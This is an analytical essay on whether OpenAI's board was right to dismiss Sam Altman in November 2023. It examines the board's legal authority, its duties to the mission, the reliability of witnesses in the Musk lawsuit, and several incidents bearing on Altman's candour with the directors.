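# Was OpenAI's Board Right to Remove Sam Altman in 2023?

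## What happened, and the separate questions it raises

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, saying he had not been candid with it. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. People have argued ever since about whether the board was right, but they are often judging different things. Some mean the board's legal power to dismiss him, others its reasons, others how it handled the dismissal, and others the outcome.

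### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outdoes people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Pursuing AGI took more computing power than the nonprofit could pay for, so in 2019 the founders set up a company that could take outside money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of its principles for pursuing the mission, came ahead of their own financial stake.

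Microsoft became OpenAI's largest outside investor. It invested a total of $13 billion in 2019, 2021 and 2023, including $10 billion in the last round, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In return it got a share of the profits and a licence to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, but no seat on the board. The staff also had money at stake. In November 2023 they were waiting for a chance to sell shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion.

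The last word on who ran this company lay with six people.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal, and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his board seat; returned as chief executive within days and to the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Lost the chair and resigned; returned with Altman, without a board seat |
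| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted to dismiss; left the board, then left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted to dismiss; stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Voted to dismiss; resigned from the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss; resigned from the board |

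D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley did not work at OpenAI, and OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal that they held no equity in it. Three other directors had resigned earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes made a majority.

The events ran as follows.

- Autumn 2023. The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence to support his complaints about Altman. By his own testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent them a 52-page memo on Altman and a similar one on Brockman.
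- Thursday 16 November. The four directors voted to dismiss Altman and to make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
- Friday 17 November. At about noon in California the board told Altman on a video call. Brockman, whose account Fortune (2023) reported the next day, was not on the call, lost the chair, and resigned from the company within hours.
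- Saturday 18 November. Investors pressed for Altman's return. That day or the next, by Sutskever's account, the four directors spoke with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival laboratory that former OpenAI staff had founded, about merging the two. The talks ended almost at once.
- Sunday 19 November. Negotiations with Altman broke down, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. He held the post for two days, by the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.
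- Monday 20 November. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wished to follow, and most of the staff signed a letter threatening to go. Sutskever signed it too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported his public regret the same morning.
- Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November. The two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, and that outside lawyers would look into the dismissal.

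### Seven questions

Witnesses mostly agree on this sequence of events but disagree about whether the board should have acted as it did. Judging the decision involves at least seven separate questions.

The removal raises seven separate questions. The first is whether the board was entitled to act, which depends on the nonprofit's bylaws and the law on directors' duties, whatever one thinks of Altman. The second is whether it had sufficient grounds. That depends on Altman's candor: whether he gave the board, unprompted, the true and complete information it needed to oversee the company, and how serious the failure was if he did not. The third is whether dismissal was proportionate, since one can accept the grounds and still think that a formal warning, new reporting duties or leave during an inquiry would have been enough. The remaining questions are whether the timing was right, with the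 share sale pending and the board reduced to six members; whether the directors explained themselves to the people affected; whether they prepared for how those people would react; and whether the results were good, judged by the mission.

The results depended on things nobody could know on 16 November. Everything else has to be judged by what the four directors knew that day or could have found out by asking. The decision is easy to confuse with its result because the result came so quickly and looked so complete.

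Suppose a charitable trust runs the only ferry to an island. Every month the manager assures the trustees that the crew has practised with the lifeboats. Then one trustee reads the ship's log and finds no drill recorded since the spring. The trust deed lets the trustees dismiss the manager, and they do so on the Friday before the August holiday. They put up a notice saying they have lost confidence in him, but never ask the skippers, who are fond of him, whether they will sail under anyone else. The skippers refuse to. By Tuesday the island has run out of milk, the manager is back and two trustees have resigned.

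These trustees had the power to act and, on most views, a good reason. It is debatable whether they should have suspended the manager until the drills resumed. They acted on a terrible weekend, without explanation or preparation. The outcome was bad, but that doesn't change the fact that the drills had stopped. The same decision on the same evidence would probably have held in February, with a relief skipper on call.

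Now suppose that the trustees have no log, only a rumour that the manager drinks, and sack him without checking it. The rumour is false. His successor happens to be the best manager the ferry has ever had, and passenger numbers double. The trustees were still wrong to sack him, but nobody on the island will say so because the ferry is doing so well.

Sutskever also judged the grounds, the process and the consequences separately. In his 2025 deposition he said that termination had been appropriate, but that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he added at trial the next year that the directors had accepted poor legal advice. He had nonetheless voted to bring Altman back because, he said, he feared the turmoil would destroy the company. On that account, his change of side was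 a judgement about consequences and not an admission that the dismissal lacked grounds, though it is often taken as one.

In a December 2023 interview summarised by Fortune (2023), Toner said the directors had aimed to make OpenAI stronger and better able to achieve its mission. She had lost her board seat by then, so the attempt had failed in that aim, but this does not show that the directors' reasons were bad. The company's later success does not show it either. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, but that figure reflects what investors expect to earn, which was never the mission.

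### The evidence and the people who gave it

Much of the reporting from that week relies on anonymous sources, some of whom were aligned with a side in the negotiations. It is fairly good on who met whom and when, but poor on motives. The day after the dismissal, Fortune reported a leading theory that it stemmed from tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial success. Within days, other reports tied the decision to a research project called Q*. Under oath in 2026, Toner described a pattern of behavior rather than a single cause.

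Sutskever's deposition is a small test of how reliable secondhand accounts are. OpenAI's lawyer read him two sentences about himself from a 2025 Wall Street Journal article whose reporter he had not spoken to. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board on which Altman could lose a vote, but denied that he had expected the staff to cheer. He said he had thought they would not feel strongly either way.

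Interviews with participants are at least named and dated, so anyone can hold the speakers to them later. But the speakers have reputations to defend, and nobody cross-examines them. According to Hetzner (2024), Toner did not speak at length until May 2024. Hetzner wrote of a "coup", a word that assumes the board had no right to do what it did. Interviews with the directors are good evidence of the reasons they give, but other evidence is needed to show whether the facts support those reasons.

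In its review for the new board, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed the people involved, including Sutskever, which gave it access the press did not have. But the public has only the summary that OpenAI issued in March 2024, four months after Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, but that he was too far removed to judge its integrity. The summary is solid evidence of what the new board concluded, but much weaker evidence of what Altman did.

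Sutskever gave his deposition under oath on 1 October 2025, with lawyers for Elon Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft present. There is no better source on his own thinking, except on the many points he could not remember. It is weaker evidence of Altman's conduct than it is reputed to be, because most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he did not check her claims with the colleagues it names.

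In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in The New Yorker, with a headline about whether Altman can be trusted. They discuss the article in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They had documents and more than two years' distance from the firing, but their subject is Altman. The presenter of WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* introduced them as seeing the firing as a key to understanding him and the problems with his leadership. Readers can learn a good deal from such an investigation about the grounds for dismissal, but the reporters had less reason to dwell on how badly the directors prepared.

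The fullest sworn record of Altman's removal is the testimony from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit purpose he had funded. A federal jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026 and sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. Lawyers on both sides tested the testimony, but they were fighting about Musk's money, and the removal came in mainly as evidence of Altman's character. The judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

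Press accounts of that testimony also need care, because they differ. Reuters ran the headline *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. In the deposition he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, that "planning" was the wrong word, and that he collected the screenshots when the outside directors asked. The transcript better supports Bloomberg's account, and a year of thinking would reflect quite differently on the board than a year of collecting evidence.

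Nearly every witness stood to gain or lose something.

| Witness | Interest |
|---|---|
| Altman | His job, which Musk asked the court to take from him. He says he has no direct shares, only an indirect interest through the startup incubator Y Combinator (Bloomberg) |
| Brockman | About $30 billion in OpenAI shares (WIRED); a defendant alongside Altman |
| Sutskever | About $7 billion in OpenAI shares; runs a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence (Reuters) |
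| Murati | Supplied much of the material in the memos, then served as interim chief executive; now has an AI company of her own |
| Toner and McCauley | No shares as directors; their own votes to defend |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive | Microsoft was a defendant, and holds a larger stake in the company than the nonprofit does (Piedmont Exedra) |
| Musk | Runs a competitor, xAI; had left the board years before the dismissal and did not witness it |

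Musk's side also paid an expert on nonprofit boards, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and based his answers on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. His evidence therefore concerns what a board should do about a dishonest chief executive and cannot show that Altman was one.

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director most in favour of merging with Anthropic. This is far from proof that she voted on Anthropic's behalf, but it is relevant when weighing her account.

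Sutskever's shares in OpenAI give him a reason to protect it, while his new company gives him a reason to hurt it. When he testified that Altman had lied, he went against his financial interest in OpenAI, and when he called the process rushed, he criticized something he had taken part in. Both statements are more believable as a result. Altman said in court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), but he would have said this whether or not it was true.

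Witnesses who agree may also be repeating one another. Toner named Sutskever's approach to her as a starting point for the dismissal, and Sutskever took most of his material from Murati, so all three accounts may rest on material from Murati's phone. Some of the evidence is first-hand. Murati testified by video that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Other parts reached the board through several people, such as the memo's claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. That claim went from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, to Murati, then to Sutskever, then to the board. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

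## The board's authority and its duty to the mission

The board's legal power to dismiss Altman comes from documents, so it does not depend on any of these witnesses. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the California attorney general, has the nonprofit's founding certificate of December 2015 and its bylaws of January 2016 attached. From these one can work out how four directors could remove both the chief executive and the chair of the board without warning either man.

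### How four votes were enough

Under the bylaws, the directors manage the corporation as its board. They are also its members, who elect and remove directors much as shareholders do in a business. The board can hold a special meeting only after giving every director 48 hours' notice, and it can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. As members, they can act without notice or a meeting once enough of them to win a vote have signed the decision and delivered it to the company, and they may remove a director "with or without cause".

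Four of the six could therefore act in two steps. First, as members, they could sign a document removing Altman and Brockman from the board. The four would then be the whole board and could decide unanimously, in writing, to dismiss the chief executive, who, like every officer, serves "at the pleasure of the Board". An employment contract might have entitled Altman to money, but not to the job. The events of 17 November fit this sequence, since both men lost their board seats.

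The 2016 text was probably out of date by then, since it allows at most seven directors and OpenAI began 2023 with nine. OpenAI also rewrote its statement of purpose at some point. The 2015 certificate refers to funding research on AI technology, while the articles quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest against the company's later restructuring, state the mission instead. The removal power seems to have remained in place through these changes. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the dismissal, a majority of directors could still add or remove board members.

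A determined lawyer might have challenged the members' decision because the corporation has no members under its certificate, and in Delaware a certificate overrides bylaws that contradict it. If a court had struck down the decision for that reason, the four directors could still have called a meeting on 48 hours' notice and won the vote on the chief executive by four to two, losing only the advantage of surprise.

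OpenAI's investors had no say in its governance. In a typical startup, venture capital firms take board seats along with their shares and so have a hand in hiring and firing senior managers, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Shareholders at other companies can also vote directors out, but investors in OpenAI had little recourse against its directors, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

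Since October 2025, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to an analysis by David Schizer summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The nonprofit can still dismiss the for-profit's directors, but Not For Private Gain notes that this right is no longer exclusive. The higher threshold alone would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because all three of the board's non-employee directors voted against him.

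### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors can breach their duties even when they use a power they legally hold. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that analysed the episode two months later, described directors' two main duties under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves reasonably about whatever is material before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. The Delaware Supreme Court settled in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that nonprofit directors are judged largely by the standards the state developed for businesses. The court also recognised that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer, the nonprofit expert who testified for Musk, gave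 this duty the same standing as the other two, saying that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation. A challenger has to rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If the challenger fails, the court will generally not ask whether the decision was a good one, because judges are no better than directors at running companies and directors who had to pay for every mistake would avoid risks. The presumption was rebutted in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, based on a short oral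 presentation.

On the duty of loyalty, the law firm Foley & Lardner found no sign that any of the four directors stood to benefit at the corporation's expense. But it allowed that they might have acted mainly to entrench themselves as a bloc of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a lot about AI. It was more doubtful that they had met their duty of care, citing the surprise removal, Brockman's exclusion, the two interim chief executives in quick succession, the few minutes' notice to Microsoft and the apparent disregard for the employee share sale. The firm also thought it unclear whether the board had consulted anyone.

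Testimony at the Musk trial has since shown that the directors did have lawyers. Witnesses blamed the lawyers' advice, although the experts Atkins (2026) consulted thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Neither explanation does the directors much credit, but bad advice could help their legal defence. The 2016 bylaws protect directors who rely in good faith on advisers they have chosen with reasonable care, and on reports from the company's own officers and employees. Sutskever's memos were such reports. The directors had also talked for weeks and had many pages in front of them, much more than the Trans Union board had. A court would probably have let the dismissal stand. No court has ruled on the dismissal, and the Musk case did not settle the question because the jury found that he had brought his claims too late, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

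But a decision can pass this test and still be a mistake. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe after about 190,000 taste tests. Its directors were well informed, and no court would have held them liable for New Coke. The tests had shown which drink people preferred but had hardly examined how they would feel about losing the old one, and within three months the company brought it back. The business judgment rule determines who gets to make a decision, so showing that the dismissal was lawful does little to show that it was a good decision.

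### The argument from the mission

The directors' own defence is more ambitious. They appeal to the mission, and one can reconstruct their reasoning as follows.

1. The directors owed their duty to humanity, through the mission, and not to investors.
2. They could not do that duty without reliable information about the company.
3. They judged that Altman was not giving it to them.
4. So they were entitled, and perhaps obliged, to act.

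In its Charter, OpenAI states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Taken literally, this is a strange promise, because humanity cannot sue a director. The law instead recognises a duty to the charity's purpose, and in practice it is state attorneys general who enforce it. The law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that current law lets directors favour the interests of "all of humanity", which are hard to ascertain, to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees.

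Those doubts seem overstated. The investors and employees had signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their own returns, and under its certificate the nonprofit "is not organized for the private gain of any person". People who accept those terms can hardly complain when the directors keep to them. But the doubts are partly right, because the mission depended on investors' money and employees' work. A director who owed Thrive Capital nothing still needed to know what would happen if it withdrew. Under the claim about humanity, a director may discount investors' losses but must still consider how investors and staff will react, because their reactions affect the mission.

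McCauley testified that she had understood the nonprofit structure as a way to resist investor pressure, and that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. OpenAI's board also had to determine if and when the company had attained AGI, a task few other boards have. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before that point. Three outsiders with other jobs could not make that judgment from public announcements alone. Yet Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to the live courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

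Still, Altman was not the directors' only source of reliable information. Under the bylaws, any director could inspect the company's books and records. The chief scientist sat on the board, and the chief technology officer's screenshots reached it without Altman's help. It is plausible, though, that part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what to ask about, and that if they have to check everything he tells them, they can no longer oversee the company as fast as it moves. How much they depend on him varies. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. Such a committee might have given the directors an independent source of information, and the more such sources a board can set up, the less it needs to replace the chief executive to do its work.

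There is good evidence that the directors judged Altman unreliable. McCauley testified that "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," and Fortune (2026) quoted Toner as listing "his resistance of board oversight" alongside his honesty and candor. Some critics thought this was a pretext. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", while Toner denied that they had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. If the directors' judgement was honest and reasonably informed, they were entitled to remove Altman, even if that judgement later turned out to be mistaken. But they had a duty to dismiss him for misleading the board only if he had in fact misled it, however sincerely they believed that he had.

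Schizer's testimony concerns whether a board may act on that judgement. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its most important responsibilities. He said the board may properly discharge a chief executive if it determines that he is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then asked him to assume that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. He called it "a big problem" when a chief executive keeps the board uninformed about launches, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

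OpenAI called its own professors in reply. John Coates of Harvard Law School testified that Schizer was repeatedly in error, but according to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters (2026), Coates's criticism concerned whether the nonprofit had got a fair deal from its for-profit arm and from Microsoft. Daniel Hemel of New York University, called to show that OpenAI's structure was normal, had found that 92 per cent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, mostly with less control over them than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. This finding also supports the old board's case, since it suggests that the authority the four directors used was unusually strong. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the subjects for OpenAI's experts as hybrid structures, dealings with affiliates, and a rebuttal on governance and deals. In the reported testimony,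 none of them disputed that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive it cannot trust.

The directors were obliged to dismiss Altman only if nothing milder would have worked. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have treated a conscious failure to oversee a company as a breach of duty in its own right. Directors who believed that their chief executive was misleading them and carried on as before would therefore have been in a worse legal position than the four who voted to remove him. But that duty requires only that directors do something, and Schizer's "cannot accept" is likewise compatible with a formal warning or a period of leave. The mission alone cannot establish that such steps would have failed, because that depends on what Altman had done and how he would have responded.

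### Toner and the collapse of the company

The argument so far concerns whether to dismiss Altman. Within days of the vote, the directors also faced the question of whether their duty to the mission could justify letting the company be destroyed. Sutskever said in his deposition that OpenAI's executives told the directors the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this was inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, and thought she had put it even more directly than that. The staff quoted the remark against the board in their open letter, and people still associate it with her.

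Around the same time, a company lawyer, whom Toner has not named, warned her that the dismissal might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. Toner described the warning to the Wall Street Journal in December 2023. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she called it an "intimidation tactic" and told the lawyer, much as she had told the executives, that even the company's destruction might align with the mission.

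The lawyer's warning was legally weak because it rested on the assumption that a director's duty is to keep the company alive. Toner's duty was to the charitable purpose the company existed to serve. Resigning does not necessarily protect a director either. In 2013 a Delaware judge let a case proceed against outside directors of Puda Coal who had quit after coming to suspect the chairman of taking the company's assets, and he remarked that simply quitting might itself be a breach. If Toner believed in the reasons for her vote, resigning would have handed the company back to a man she did not trust. The lawyer did have a point about the duty of care, though. By Monday the directors knew that nearly all the staff were ready to leave, which they had not known on Thursday. A careful director has to reconsider after learning something that important, but she may still decide to stay.

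The Charter supports Toner's answer better than her critics usually allow. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider "our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Typically, this would apply once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By promising this, OpenAI accepted that its mission could one day require it to stop competing. The nonprofit's members could also vote to dissolve it, and under the 2015 certificate its remaining assets would then go to another charity or to the government for a public purpose.

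Other parts of the Charter point the other way. OpenAI also wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. This supports the objection that a collapsed OpenAI could not serve the mission, since it would have no researchers, no models and no influence over anyone who had them. The promise to assist a rival also covers only an orderly handover to a careful project that is about to succeed. The weekend's brief talks with Anthropic come closest to that, but the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, which has shareholders and is not bound by the Charter.

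Toner was right that OpenAI's mission and the company are different things, and that a board that could never consider losing the company would have no real power over it. But showing that OpenAI's collapse in these circumstances would have served the mission requires a further argument, which the Charter does not contain. The trustees of a charity that exists to eradicate a disease, for example, may truthfully say that closing could be consistent with its mission, and they should close it once the disease is gone. That would not justify closing because all the nurses had left in one weekend to work for a cosmetics firm while people were still sick.

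Sutskever, who had voted with her, drew the same distinction under oath. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later left over the closure of its long-term safety teams, supported Altman's return for a similar reason. She testified that she had feared the company would otherwise collapse into Microsoft.

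## Was lack of candor sufficient grounds for dismissal?

The board gave one reason when it announced the dismissal, which was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The directors did not legally need a reason, but they needed good grounds for thinking a successful chief executive was untrustworthy if they were going to dismiss him for it. Those grounds are mainly a handful of incidents between late 2022 and the autumn of 2023. People who agree on what happened often disagree about how bad it was.

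### What candor requires

Candor here means giving the board, unprompted, the information it needs to oversee the company. American law has a similar rule for anyone who acts on another's behalf. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that courts often follow, agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they know the other person would want. This standard is demanding because a chief executive can answer every question truthfully and still fall short if the directors don't know what to ask.

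The ferry manager lies if he tells the trustees that the crew has practised with the lifeboats when he knows it has not. If he never mentions that the drills have stopped, that is an omission. If he says the crew trains every month but means first aid, his statement is true but misleading. If he reports the missed drills on page 40 of a document that arrives late, he has communicated badly. The trustees may then know as little as if he had lied, but they have less reason to expect the same thing next month. Fraud requires more than any of these, because he would have to deceive the trustees on purpose and cause them a loss by doing so, for instance by billing them for lifeboats he never bought.

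The board accused Altman only of a lack of candor. The day after the dismissal, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance. The case against Altman is therefore about oversight.

1. A board can oversee a company only if the chief executive is candid with it.
2. Altman repeatedly failed to be candid.
3. His failures concerned material facts.
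4. So the board could no longer oversee him.

The first step holds only to the extent that directors lack other sources of information, and OpenAI's directors had a few. The second and third steps depend on the incidents. *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about the Walt Disney Company's payout to a departing president, provides a usable test for "material." The Delaware Supreme Court treated information as material if it was relevant to a decision and important enough to matter to directors taking proper care over it.

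### Six incidents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without first telling its outside directors. Toner has described seeing the screenshots on Twitter, but in a Business Insider account quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first heard after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts could be true, and in neither did Altman tell her. Toner concluded that he was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to Robertson and colleagues. Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers called her as a witness, but Toner has no such tie and told much the same story.

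Taylor and Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, answered this charge in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT had started as a research project and ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a fairly good answer, since hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the product to take off. Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company and sat on the same board, do not seem to have told the outside directors either. The omission was probably careless, and ChatGPT looked minor at the time.

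The OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to excuse. OpenAI announced it in 2021 as a way to invest in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other partners, but Altman legally owned it, as Axios reported in February 2024. In a podcast interview that May, Toner said that Altman had not told the board, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which OpenAI's lawyer put to Sutskever, a director overheard someone at a dinner party in the summer of 2023 complaining about where the fund's profits went. The directors then spent months finding out who owned it. Executives first told them the arrangement was for tax reasons, and later that it had been the fastest way to set up the fund.

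OpenAI says the arrangement was temporary and that Altman took no fees or profits from the fund. In 2024 it transferred control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, a partner there. Nobody has produced evidence that Altman made money from it. But directors cannot police conflicts of interest unless they know who owns what, so the ownership was material even if he earned nothing. The changing explanations harmed him more than the arrangement did.

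Some of the other complaints about Altman's finances don't show a lack of candor. Musk's lawyer, Molo, suggested at trial that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI, when he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator. Altman's lawyers complained to the judge about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. His Senate answer was incomplete, but by that summer OpenAI's website described the Y Combinator interest, so any director could have read about it. Zilis was also uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. But they had disclosed those investments to the board, so her objection was to their judgement.

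Two incidents from the winter of 2022 concern safety. In one, the directors were discussing three contentious additions to the unreleased GPT-4. According to Hagey, Altman told them that the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that was supposed to review models before release, had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. If this is right, Altman made a false statement about safety to the people responsible for overseeing it.

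Hagey does not name her sources for this meeting, and Sutskever has denied a detail elsewhere in her article. But Toner said on the record in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. His general reply, that he was not trying to deceive the board, is compatible with an honest mistake. A busy chief executive who hears that a review is going well may report it as finished. That would clear him of lying, but it would not help the directors much, since they relied on the panel to make up for being unable to examine the model themselves.

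That winter Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the panel had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the test among the red flags that led to the dismissal. In Hagey's account, neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned it during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out.

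Microsoft's release seems to have done no harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that the model itself posed no major risk, but she thought it important to set a precedent of following the process reliably, according to the news site CryptoRank. The facts were also hard to establish, because Microsoft first denied to the New York Times in 2024 that the Indian tests had used an OpenAI model, then withdrew the denial after the article appeared. If Altman knew about the release when he sat in that meeting, he withheld something any director would have wanted to hear. If he did not, an employee in the corridor knew more about the company's safety process than its chief executive did.

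The best-supported falsehood concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account differed from Altman's, and she sent the model for review anyway.

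Peters wrote that Altman had lied to Murati. Futurism's *Under Oath* more cautiously described the statement as something he had "incorrectly" told her, which better fits what Murati could know. She could learn from Kwon that the statement was false, but not whether Altman knew it was. He might have misunderstood Kwon or treated a passing remark as a ruling. Murati's testimony also weakens Molo's hypothetical question to Schizer, because she said the model did go to review. And since Altman made the claim to an executive, it bears on his candor with the board only as evidence of a habit.

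The last incident began in October 2023, when Toner and two co-authors published a study that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own model. Altman wanted her off the board. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave. When Sutskever mentioned this to McCauley, she was taken aback, because she had said no such thing. In The New Yorker that December, Charles Duhigg quoted a person familiar with Altman's perspective, who said Altman admitted having been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

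Sutskever said in his deposition that he had at one point supported Toner's departure and that writing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, so Altman had not invented the idea that some directors wanted her gone. The alleged falsehood concerned only McCauley's position. Toner also had a personal stake, since Altman had tried to remove her before she voted to dismiss him.

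Even so, I would rank this as the most serious of the six.

A chief executive who misreports to directors what their colleagues have said can influence who judges him, and no paperwork can make up for that. From the board's point of view, this conduct was also well attested, because Sutskever and McCauley could compare notes directly. In testimony quoted by Slashdot, Toner listed "his manipulation of board processes" among her reasons for the vote.

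### What the Sutskever memos contained

Sutskever's memo on Altman was 52 pages long, but Farrow and Marantz wrote of about seventy pages. The larger figure most likely covers everything Sutskever sent, including the memo on Brockman, which would then be a little under twenty pages long. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers still had no copy of the Brockman memo, and Sutskever's lawyer told them they had never asked for one.

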